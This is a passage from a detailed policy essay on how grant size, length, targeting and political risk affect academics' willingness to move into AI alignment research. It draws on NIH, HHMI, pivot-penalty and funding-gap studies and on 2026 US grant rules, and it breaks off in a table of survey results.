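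Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, argues that the effort scientists put into applying for grants may be useful. In his simplest model, n identical scientists compete for one grant, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to their effort. The total cost of their effort is (n − 1)/n of the grant's value. If ten scientists compete for a grant worth $300,000 to the winner, their effort costs them $270,000 in total. A lottery would avoid this cost, and choosing at random would do no harm because the scientists are identical. But the contest is better than a lottery if each unit of effort benefits society by more than it costs the scientist. This could happen if applicants pursue or share the ideas in their proposals even when they lose.

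Myers also analysed a survey of 2,640 American professors who seek grants. On average, they expected to spend about seven hours a week on fundraising and twenty on research, and to bring in $130,000 a year. After adjusting for expected funding and other differences, his main estimates showed no clear sign that professors who planned more fundraising planned less research, though those who planned more teaching and administration did. This is only modest support for the idea that writing proposals is useful, because the figures are professors' own forecasts for the next five years and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey.

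The effort of writing a proposal could be unusually useful in alignment, because a good proposal requires some of the research itself, such as working out what would count as evidence that a model is deceiving its users. But the contest models also assume that better ideas make stronger proposals, at least on average. If reviewers disagree about which alignment ideas are good, an applicant may do better with a polished plan in a familiar style, and the contest will be worse at selecting the best work.

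Disagreement among reviewers can also increase the number of applications. In a model by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani that Carnehl and colleagues describe, noisier reviewing makes the outcome depend less on merit, so more people with weak proposals apply. Some of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project may have come from researchers who thought they had a chance because the fund was new and its standards were unsettled.

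## Natural experiments and citation data on changing research topics

Two large studies give a better idea of switching costs than the invented $60,000 in the example above. One examines which American medical researchers apply when a funder offers money for a particular topic, and the other examines how researchers' citations change when they move away from their earlier work.

### Targeted calls at the NIH

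In most applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, scientists can propose almost anything related to health. The rest respond to targeted calls, for which the NIH sets money aside. One such call was for new technologies to study the human microbiome. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

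The estimate would be misleading if the NIH issued calls mainly on fashionable topics, since scientists might have moved to those anyway. NIH staff told Myers that they mostly try to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, although Congress also asks for work on particular diseases. If scientists find the neglected topics unattractive for other reasons, the estimate will overstate the cost of changing topics.

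Myers measured how close each scientist was to each call with the algorithm that PubMed, a database of medical papers, uses to find related articles. It compares the terms in the call with the terms in the scientist's earlier papers:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) / √f(j)

The sum runs over all terms j. The factor λ depends on how often a term appears in a document, and f is how common the term is in the whole literature. Two documents that both use the word "dengue" often are therefore much more similar by this measure than two that both use "cells" often.

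In one of Myers's examples, a scientist's starting project is a trial of a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a closer next project than average. A DNA vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV, would be about average, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses would be further away than average. These three projects are spaced about one standard deviation apart.

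He then modelled the chance that a given scientist applies to a given call:

P(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected rivals

The purse is the total money on offer. A large purse attracts rivals, who deter other scientists from applying, so a simple comparison of large and small calls understates how much scientists care about money. No record exists of how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers estimated the number. He first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and purse alone. He then added up the predictions for all the other scientists to get the expected number of rivals, and used that number to estimate the full equation.

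The data cover 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call. The average chance of applying was about one in 1,800, or roughly 11,000 applications in total. In one version of the model, a scientist whose work was one standard deviation more similar to a call was 0.18 percentage points more likely to apply, while a one standard deviation increase in the money on offer added only 0.04 points. Across the versions that used this scale, similarity had between three and six times the effect of money. Leaving rivals out of the model would have made the effect of money look more than 40% smaller.

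The effect of similarity is also concentrated among the scientists whose work is closest to a call. Being in the top percentile has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the paper. So scientists at the 80th percentile hardly respond to a call, even though they are closer to it than most of their colleagues. The top percentile of the NIH's potential applicants is about 1,400 people out of 140,000.

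### The price of a small move

The published paper's abstract says, without giving a dollar figure, that moving a scientist to slightly different topics takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The abstract of the 2018 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science*, said that moving one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published paper's online appendix also gives a fourfold increase, but in expected funding. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so a 10% rise in expected funding produces about a 1% change in similarity.

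The ratio is a better guide to other fields than the dollar amount. If a fourfold increase costs an extra $1 million, the starting point must be about $330,000 a year, which is typical for an NIH grant but large for a computer scientist. Even the ratio is high, since the vaccine researcher would need about four times the expected funding before she was as willing to work on SIV as on dengue.

Suppose the same ratio held for the professor in the topic-choice example, whose application on her current topic was worth $57,000 in expectation. An alignment application would have to be worth $228,000. At the Alignment Project's success rate of about 7.5%, that would require a grant of $3 million, but the project offered about $600,000. Alternatively, the fund could keep its grants the same size and accept 38% of applicants.

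Targeted calls can still work, because that calculation is for a typical scientist. A funder with 60 grants to award needs to attract only the few hundred scientists who are already close to the topic or curious about it, and they will switch to it for much less money. The price becomes a problem when a funder wants to expand the field well beyond them.

Myers's estimate also combines several obstacles to changing topics, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for equipment, training or time. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost over $100,000, scientists have expertise that loses value when they move, and many like their current subject.

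### Who applies, and what they do next

Scientists who won targeted grants changed direction, and Myers reports in his slides that the changes lasted. This is good evidence that the grants caused the change. The winners also published at least as much as scientists with open grants. Myers concludes that more productive scientists may pursue targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost.

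These people would be hard to pick out in advance. Before the funding decision, applicants to targeted calls had an average of 17.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 17.5 for open applicants. Afterwards, targeted applicants averaged 10.3 and open applicants 9.0. These averages include people who didn't win funding. Part of the difference could come from the type of research, since 60% of the targeted proposals involved human subjects and only 38% of the open ones did. Counting papers also doesn't show whether the NIH filled the gaps it was worried about.

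Myers cautions that his results apply to targeted calls at the scale the NIH used. Such calls account for about one in seven applications in his comparison of grant outcomes. An agency that put half its budget into them would have to recruit researchers whose work is further from the target topic, which would cost more.

Taking money away can also change what scientists do. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) describes a study by Furman and colleagues of President Bush's 2001 limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research. American scientists fell 30–40% behind their foreign counterparts in publishing on the subject. They later caught up, largely by working with people abroad.

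### The pivot penalty

A professor who changes topic also has to consider how other researchers will receive the new work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied this using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015.

Pivot size measures how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work, based on the journals it cites. It is one minus the cosine similarity between how often the paper cites each journal and how often the author's papers from the previous three years did. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the new paper and the earlier ones have no cited journals in common. If an author used to cite journals A and B equally and the new paper cites B and C equally, the pivot size is 0.5. For a paper with several authors, pivot size is the average across them.

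The Physics World article *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, meaning they were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer. The penalty for larger pivots appears in 93.5% of fields and among both younger and older researchers, and it has grown over time in most fields.

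These figures leave out papers that never appeared in a journal. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints and found that nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were eventually published, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. That would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. (Their supplement describes this as a fall of about two-thirds, but it is a fall of one-third.)

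People who pivot may differ from people who don't, so Hill and colleagues studied retractions, which give researchers who had been building on the retracted paper a reason to change topics. They compared researchers who had repeatedly cited one of 13,455 retracted papers with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group made larger pivots, and fewer of their papers were hits.

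This makes it more likely that pivoting itself lowers impact. But a professor who moves into alignment in response to a funding call is in a somewhat different situation, because she has found a question she likes and has money to work on it. A researcher whose topic has just collapsed has also lost some of the work she was building on, and may not have had a good topic to move to.

### COVID-19 as a test of a topic in demand

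The pandemic is a closer parallel, because it drew people towards a new subject. Hill and colleagues compared about 83,000 COVID-19 papers with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. Because the papers were too recent to have collected many citations, Hill and colleagues rated each one by the share of its journal's past papers that had become hits.

COVID-19 papers did better than others on average, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier research. A popular topic can therefore offset part of the penalty for moving. An immunologist and a physicist modelling infections both gained from the demand for COVID-19 research, but the immunologist lost little by moving, and the physicist lost more.

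The penalty was less consistent for COVID-19 papers than the headline result suggests, appearing in only 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. Some of the exceptions may be noise, since a field needed only 20 papers to count. Still, many fields show no clear sign that researchers who moved further to study COVID-19 published in worse journals.

The COVID-19 papers were also less likely than others to name a grant, whatever the size of the pivot. Thousands of scientists changed subject before any funder had paid them to, which is evidence against the claim that funding structure determines what academics study. But a scientist can write a paper or two on a new subject without leaving the old one. The pandemic shows that researchers can start on a new topic quickly without a grant, but it does not show that they can stay on it for years while paying students.

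### Objections to the pivot penalty

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, had one evaluator assess an earlier version of the paper (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The evaluator thought that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain some of the results, and that fields might be a better basis than journals for measuring pivots.

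Hill and colleagues answer the last objection fairly well in the published version, where the penalty remains when they use 154 fields in place of journals. The penalty is also similar when they count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition of unusual papers probably isn't the main explanation. Changing journal preferences matter more for the COVID-19 results, which depend entirely on where papers appeared. If editors were eager for anything on the virus, COVID-19 papers would score well whatever their quality.

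The pivot penalty describes only a researcher's first papers on a new subject, because it compares each paper with the author's work from the previous three years. A professor who moves to alignment for good stops counting as a pivoter once she has worked on it for a few years. Many large pivots may also be side projects that their authors never followed up. A funder deciding whether to support a ten-year move would want to know how such researchers were doing in year eight, which the penalty doesn't measure.

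The objection about benefits is the most serious one for alignment. Citations measure what a researcher gains from a paper, but society may gain much more from a decent paper on a neglected problem than from another good one on a crowded problem. There is also evidence that outsiders can do very well. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) found that after a star scientist dies, researchers from outside the field publish more in it, and their papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They seem to have stayed out earlier because they were reluctant to challenge the star, not because the star controlled money or journals.

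### What might make moving easier

Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot study, told Physics World that institutions could help by providing funding and protected time to explore, and by pairing newcomers with established scholars in the new field. This advice is sensible, but his own data give it only limited support. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors have more impact, but within each group the papers with larger pivots still have less impact, and this is also true both among papers with grants and among those without. Grant-funded papers also tend to have small pivots, as you would expect when funders pay people to carry out plans based on their previous work.

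Changing fields may carry a smaller penalty at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that an average-sized change of discipline lowers doctoral applicants' chance of admission from 15.0% to about 14.2%. The estimated penalty is 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, although in the main test this difference could be due to chance. Admission and citations are too different to compare directly, but a penalty of less than one percentage point is unlikely to stop many people. Fellowships for new doctoral students could therefore bring people into alignment more cheaply than grants meant to move their professors.

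### Which fields are close to alignment

The ranking below, nearest first, is an inference from the methods, vocabulary and publication venues that each field shares with alignment research. Neither Myers nor Hill and colleagues measured any field's distance from alignment.

| Field | What carries over | What a newcomer would have to learn | Likely distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning robustness | Models, code, conferences and experience of breaking systems | How to study failures that come from what a model has learned to pursue, as well as from odd inputs | Small |
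| Learning theory | Mathematics of how trained models behave on new data, and many of the same conferences | Experiments on large models, which often behave in ways the theory doesn't cover | Small to moderate |
| Formal verification | Precise specifications and proofs | Machine learning, and how to work on goals that nobody can yet specify | Moderate to large |
| Economics | Models of incentives and hidden information | Most of machine learning, and a new set of journals and colleagues | Large |

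For some questions, formal verification could be closer to alignment than learning theory is. For example, a verification researcher who already proves properties of neural networks is probably closer to alignment than a learning theorist who has never trained one.

The distance also depends on the question a researcher chooses. An economist who started running experiments on language models would be making a very large pivot, but the economists in the Alignment Project are applying their existing theory to AI systems and can keep citing much of the same literature. A funder could therefore write a separate call for each field, in terms that field already uses. On Myers's evidence, this should attract more applicants than a moderate increase in the money would.

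Researchers who need to change their topic least are the cheapest to attract, but a grant to them may also achieve the least, since they might have done alignment research anyway. An economist or a verification researcher costs more to attract and will probably struggle at first, but without the grant she would almost certainly have worked on something else.

### From medicine to computer science

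Myers's estimates come from medicine, and most of the grant applications he examined date from around 2004. Changing topics may be easier in computer science. A robustness researcher can use the same chips and much of the same software for alignment, while a biologist changing topics may need new equipment and animals. AI researchers are also used to their methods going out of date.

Evidence from machine learning suggests that researchers can also lose impact by not changing topics. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers the period after 2013, when deep learning took over the field. Researchers who kept more closely to their earlier topics published more papers, but those papers had less impact, and this disadvantage grew gradually over the decade. So in a field that is changing quickly, the pivot penalty may be a poor guide to what a researcher loses by moving. This is only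 partly reassuring for alignment, because people who moved to deep learning joined a field with enormous commercial demand, and someone who moves to alignment theory may find a much smaller audience.

The pivot study covers computer science, but its measure works badly there. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and citation databases treat each year's conference as a new journal. A researcher who has cited the same conference for ten years can therefore appear to have pivoted. Hill and colleagues suggest this is one reason that, among the fields without a penalty, the three largest are all small branches of computing. The larger branches show the usual penalty, but its size is uncertain.

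Other differences could make changing topics harder in computer science. An NIH applicant who answers a targeted call usually stays within medicine, where the new topic already has journals, reviewers and jobs. Academic alignment research has fewer of these. AI researchers can also get money and jobs from companies, so a public grant may influence them less than an NIH grant influences a biologist.

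AISI could measure much of this directly, because it has the text of its call and the names of more than 800 applicants, whose earlier papers are mostly public. If it also compiled a comparison list of researchers who could have applied but didn't, it could repeat Myers's analysis for alignment and find out how far outside the field its money reached.

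## Comparisons of grant length, freedom and concentration

Researchers who change topic usually do worse at first, so a three-year grant may run out before their work improves. A longer or freer award might give them time to recover. Several studies have looked for this effect by comparing researchers funded on different terms.

### HHMI investigators and NIH grant holders

The best-known comparison is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It tests whether scientists behave as Manso's model predicts when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, comes close to funding scientists this way. The paper compares HHMI with the NIH, which the three economists describe in *NIH Peer Review* as the largest single funder of life-science research.

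| | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Purpose | Supports a person, who can change direction at will | Supports a project with stated aims |
| First renewal | Fairly lenient | As demanding as any other review |
| If renewal fails | Two more years of shrinking support | The money stops |
| Feedback | Advice from leading scientists | Reviewers' comments on the application |

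The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The economists estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like appointees. They compared how each group's output changed over time, which removes any fixed difference in ability between the groups.

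HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. Their papers used newer keywords, and those keywords changed more after the appointment, which suggests the investigators moved into new subjects.

The main doubt is that HHMI may have selected scientists whose work was about to improve anyway. Its judges look for people who are about to do something important, and they may see signs of it that aren't in any publication record, so weighting by past record can't correct for them. The economists reply that scientists who were simply getting better wouldn't also produce more flops.

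That reply is weaker than it sounds, because HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind. Suppose a scientist in the comparison group writes 100 papers, of which ten are flops and five are among the most cited 1%. The estimates imply that a similar HHMI investigator writes 139 papers, with about 13.5 flops and about ten top papers. The share of flops is roughly 10% in both cases, while the share of top papers rises from 5% to 7%. If HHMI had only picked improving scientists, the share of flops should probably have fallen, so the steady share still suggests some extra risk-taking, though the changes in keywords are better evidence of it.

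The HHMI name itself might also attract citations. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by looking at papers that scientists had already published when HHMI appointed them. Those papers gained citations compared with similar papers by other people, but the gain was small and brief, so prestige is unlikely to explain much of the difference in top papers.

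Even if the whole effect is real, nobody can tell which part of the HHMI appointment produced it, because the appointment combines a long term, freedom, good advice, generous funding and a gradual phase-out of that funding for researchers who aren't renewed. A public agency that copied only the five-year term might get very little of the benefit. Isolating the effect of grant length requires an experiment, such as the survey in which Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham offered professors hypothetical grants.

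HHMI also chooses among scientists with strong records in established fields. A funder doing the same for alignment would find few professors with ten years of alignment papers to judge. It could instead choose people who had done excellent work in other fields, like the economists and physicists in the Alignment Project. But a person-based award lets its holder follow her own interests, so she may move away from alignment as easily as towards it. The HHMI result is good evidence that unrestricted funding helps scientists change direction, but it gives no reason to expect them to choose the direction a funder wants.

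### Block funding and competitive grants

Block funding also doesn't tie researchers to a project plan, and it reaches people no national panel has selected. In a chapter for the OECD, Larrue describes the argument between supporters of competitive and non-competitive funding as entrenched. Critics of competitive funding say that panels prefer safe projects.

Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, used a survey that asked scientists in Japan how they had paid for the research behind particular papers. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its combination of cited journals was. On average, papers from competitive projects were more novel than papers from internal block funding, the opposite of what critics of competitive funding would expect.

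However, Wang and colleagues found that competitive funding was associated with more novelty than block funding only among high-status researchers, such as senior and male ones. Among junior and female researchers, it was associated with less novelty. They conclude that selection panels are less receptive to new ideas from low-status researchers, and that secure funding matters most for these researchers.

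Another explanation fits the same data. Junior researchers have more to lose from a rejection, so they may propose safer projects however the panel would have judged bolder ones. If so, the remedy would be to make rejection less damaging to them, and retraining reviewers would achieve little. The study also compares published papers at a single point in time, without random assignment, and a paper with unusual references may be muddled rather than original.

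The finding matters for alignment because many of the people who want to work on it are early in their careers. If the Japanese pattern holds in computer science, professors who are already eminent in another field will submit the most original alignment proposals to open competitions, and new assistant professors will submit cautious ones. Block funding would suit the newcomers better, but only in departments that have hired them. A head of department with no alignment researchers has no particular reason to spend block money on the subject. American professors can't count on much block funding, since federal research money comes mostly through competitions. Their nearest equivalent is the start-up package that a university gives a new hire.

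### Large grants and small ones

Allen and Taufer worry that US funding for computing is going to fewer, larger efforts. Whether that is bad for science depends partly on how much a researcher's output grows with her budget.

A simple way to describe diminishing returns is

output = k × (funding)^β, with β between 0 and 1

If β is 0.5, a researcher needs four times the money to double her output. One researcher with $1.2 million then produces half as much as four similar researchers with $300,000 each produce combined. The smaller β is, the stronger the case for spreading money out.

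Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie's *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) compared grant size with scientific impact among Canadian university researchers in three fields. Researchers with larger grants had more impact in total but less per dollar. Those who won extra money from a second federal agency were no more productive than those who didn't. Fortin and Currie recommend funding a wide range of researchers rather than a few "excellent" ones.

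Comparisons of people with large and small grants are subject to selection bias, but here the bias works against the finding, since better scientists presumably win the larger grants. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren got closer to a causal estimate in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) by comparing NIH applicants whose scores fell just either side of the funding line. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Many of the unsuccessful applicants probably found other funding and continued their research.

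In a companion study of NIH fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, Jacob and Lefgren again found that funding led to about one extra publication over five years, which for these younger scientists was an increase of about 20%. A fellowship also costs far less than $1.7 million. Publication counts are a crude measure, and the researchers in the two studies differ in many ways, but a funder trying to build up a field could fund many fellowships for the price of one large grant.

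*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics in life science and medicine* (2023), by Ryosuke Ohniwa and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on how grants affect the opening of new topics. It counts publications containing emerging keywords (terms whose use is rising quickly) before and after researchers won Japanese government grants. Researchers with larger grants each produced more of these publications, but the smallest grants, below 5 million yen a year (a few tens of thousands of dollars), produced the most per yen. Schemes that gave small sums to varied researchers without outstanding records also produced more per yen than schemes for established top researchers. The measure can't easily distinguish researchers who start a topic from those who join it early, but a funder that wants more people working on alignment would value both.

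Carter Bloch, Jesper Schneider and Thomas Sinkjær studied Danish centres of excellence in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) and found, by contrast, that performance rose with grant size, up to a point. Over ten years, performance fell in the largest centres and rose in the smaller half. These results suggest that a grant can be too small as well as too large. The centres also attracted further money and spent most of it on early-career staff.

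The formula above also fails when a project has a minimum cost. If an experiment on a large model needs $500,000 of compute, four researchers with $300,000 each can't run it separately. The case for small grants is therefore much stronger for alignment theory and small-model experiments than for work on large models, unless researchers can get the compute some other way.

Funders can find it hard to act on diminishing returns even when they believe in them. In May 2017 the NIH announced a limit on how much grant support one scientist could hold, roughly equal to three standard grants, to free money for younger researchers. Established scientists objected that the limit would penalise productive laboratories and discourage collaboration, and the agency dropped the plan the next month. A new field has few large laboratories to oppose such a limit, so a funder that intends to spread money widely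 would do better to set one in the first round than after ten years.

### Early winners and the Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of already recognized scientists to receive more recognition. This effect could concentrate funding among a few scientists even if no funder intended it.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt analyzed every review score and decision from a Dutch grant competition for recent PhD graduates. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, a gap of about €180,000.

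Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners did better in later competitions because the first grant had improved their research. Having won a grant seems to have been an advantage in itself. Part of the gap in later funding also arose because those who had narrowly missed the first grant applied for later ones less often.

In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with those who had narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than ten percentage points, but those who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. This must be partly because weaker scientists who missed out had left, but the study found that such departures couldn't explain the whole difference.

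These results suggest that a funder's first competition in a new field has large effects that depend partly on chance. In a mature field, a young researcher who loses one competition can usually find a senior colleague with money or another panel that knows the subject. Academic alignment research has fewer of both. The winners of the first round are also likely to review the second, so a mistaken preference for one approach could last for years.

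The Dutch finding about reapplication suggests a remedy. Some of the 41 shortlisted applicants whom AISI turned down probably came close to being funded. AISI could tell them so and invite them to apply again at almost no cost. A small award to develop the proposal further would cost more, but it would also keep a student employed in the meantime.

### When the money stops

Gaps between grants are common and can last months, even for a successful professor, because the NSF funds only about one in five proposals. The comparisons so far have not accounted for these gaps or for grants that end early.

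In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues linked university payrolls to American tax and census records to follow the staff of laboratories that depended on a single standard NIH grant. Some laboratories had their grant renewed on time, while others waited more than 30 days for the new money.

A delay of that kind raised the probability that a staff member was not working in the United States by 40%, from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. Roughly half of this increase appears to come from people who left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people in laboratories without such a delay. The effects were worst for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

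These laboratories eventually got their renewals, so the damage came from the timing alone. In an earlier study, *Science, interrupted* (2023), Tham found that laboratories cut their spending around a funding gap and that having other grants helped protect them. This supports some concentration, since a laboratory with two grants is less likely to lose all its staff at once. A funder could give the same protection more cheaply by offering a bridging grant that pays salaries for six months, or by deciding on renewals a year before the old grant ends.

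A machine learning student who loses her stipend has better-paid options than a biologist in the same position, and she may continue to work on alignment at a company. Her departure is therefore a smaller loss to the field than the biology figures suggest, but the university loses her just as permanently.

Tania Babina and colleagues studied larger shocks in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023). They used records from 22 American universities to find cases where federal funding for a narrow field had fallen sharply but temporarily, for reasons specific to that field. Affected researchers published less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and of higher quality. These researchers were also less likely to start high-technology companies. They took out more patents, but the patents were less general and other inventors cited them less.

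Private money explains much of this pattern. After the cuts, researchers got more of their funding from companies, which replaced part of the lost money and kept more control over the results. A similar cut to alignment funding would probably push professors towards AI companies, which have the money and the interest. Some of that research would be useful, but a professor who depends on a developer would find it hard to publish evidence that its systems are unsafe. General theory, which Arrow argued companies will neglect, would disappear first.

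### Cancelled grants in the United States

American researchers used to expect that a federal grant would almost certainly run its full term. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of them. In a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, Michael Liu and colleagues counted 694 grants that the NIH terminated between late February and early April. They were worth about $1.8 billion, with roughly $540 million of it still unspent.

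The NSF began its own cancellations that April. It said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe on free speech. Universities study misinformation far more than AI companies do, so the policy covered part of academic AI safety research. It did not cover alignment in the narrower sense, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness.

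Working on a favoured subject only partly protects a grant, because some cancellations had nothing to do with the research. In the summer of 2025 the NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, worth $108 million, during a dispute over the university's handling of antisemitism. Within weeks, a federal judge ordered the agency to restore them. *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), a report by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, lists cancellations for unrelated reasons as one of four abuses of the grant system.

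Courts offer researchers limited protection. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in a preliminary decision about NIH grants, that claims for terminated money probably belong in a special court that hears contract claims against the government. A university that wins there may eventually receive compensation, but by then the students and postdoctoral researchers the grant paid will have found other jobs.

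### The 2026 proposal on political control of grants

The administration has since tried to make this kind of control standard in federal grants. It began with an executive order in August 2025 that told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to require review by political appointees and to put a clause in every grant allowing the government to end it for convenience. Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* identifies the order as the origin of the current proposal.

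OMB published the proposed rule on 29 May 2026. Senior appointees or people they designate would examine every competitive award before it became final and decide whether it advanced the president's policy priorities. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, nobody would review their decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that agencies could also suspend or end an active discretionary award at any time if they judged that doing so was in their interest. Government purchasing contracts already contain similar terms.

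The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) gives its official reasons as transparency, accountability and preventing the waste of taxpayers' money. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public money, and peer reviewers are not accountable to voters. But a government can set priorities by choosing which competitions to hold, as it does with targeted calls, without reserving the right to stop a project halfway. According to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a society of biologists, OMB concedes that it couldn't quantify the rule's costs.

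The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Leading universities asked the administration to withdraw it, as Singh (2026) reported in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*. Congress then passed a temporary spending law, which the president signed on 2 September, that bars OMB from finalising this rule or a substantially similar one before 11 December. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

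Individual agencies have tried to adopt parts of the rule anyway. A letter from more than 100 organisations names NASA, the departments of agriculture, energy, education and housing, and the NSF (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). The NSF has since dropped its plan to make grants easier to cancel (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). It intends to wait for final government-wide rules before making any related changes, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies. In October, however, the NSF removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The American Political Science Association criticises the removal in its *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026).

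In early December 2026, the rule was not in force but could still take effect. Congress had not yet agreed on spending after 11 December. According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), another temporary law, running until February or March, looked most likely. If that law leaves out the block on the rule, OMB can finish it, and opponents will probably sue.

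CAPLAW's *Understanding the Proposed Changes to the Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains that grants made before the rule takes effect would keep their old terms unless they are amended. Long grants could therefore come under the new terms, because an agency that pays in yearly instalments normally amends the grant each time it adds money. Awarding the full amount at the start, as the NSF now mostly does, would avoid those amendments, though the university still draws the money as it spends it and can lose whatever is left. Even the old terms let agencies end some awards that no longer served their priorities, and the administration relied on this in 2025.

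How much the risk of cancellation matters to a professor choosing a long project depends on how likely she thinks it is. At a hypothetical 5% chance of cancellation each year, a five-year grant has a 77% chance of running to the end and a ten-year grant has a 60% chance. A ten-year American grant also spans at least two presidential elections, and the next president may not share the current one's interest in interpretability.

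Manso's model can show how such a risk affects the choice between a familiar method and a new one. If the second period of research goes ahead only with probability s, the new method is worth trying first when

b > a / (1 + s(b′ − a))

In the earlier example, where s was in effect 1, the new method needed an initial chance of success above 40%. If s falls to 0.6, it needs a chance above about 43%. This rise is small, so the risk of cancellation alone shouldn't stop many professors from trying something new.

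The greater harm is likely to be in hiring. A professor whose grant disappears can return to her old topic because the university still pays her salary, but a third-year doctoral student can't easily do the same. Tham's results show that people in the student's position leave after much smaller interruptions. An American agency could therefore make a ten-year promise to alignment researchers more believable by guaranteeing students' stipends to the end of their degrees, whatever happens to the project.

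## Experiments on grant terms and peer review

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American professors hypothetical grants with randomly chosen lengths and sizes. This isolated two of the terms that the HHMI comparison couldn't separate.

Real grants vary too little to show how their terms affect research. Myers and Tham examined 222,041 grants that funders other than businesses made to about 150 large American universities between 2000 and 2012. The median grant was $300,000 over three years, and hardly any lasted more than six. Longer grants were also larger, by about $500,000 for each extra year, so comparing long grants with short ones would mostly mean comparing rich laboratories with ordinary ones.

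### What professors would do with a grant

Myers and Tham emailed about 132,000 professors and used the answers of 4,175. Each professor imagined suddenly receiving between $100,000 and $2 million, to spend on any research over a fixed period of two to ten years. From a list of five changes the grant would let them make, they picked the two most important. The last two columns of the table show Myers and Tham's estimates converted into percentage points.

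| Change | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

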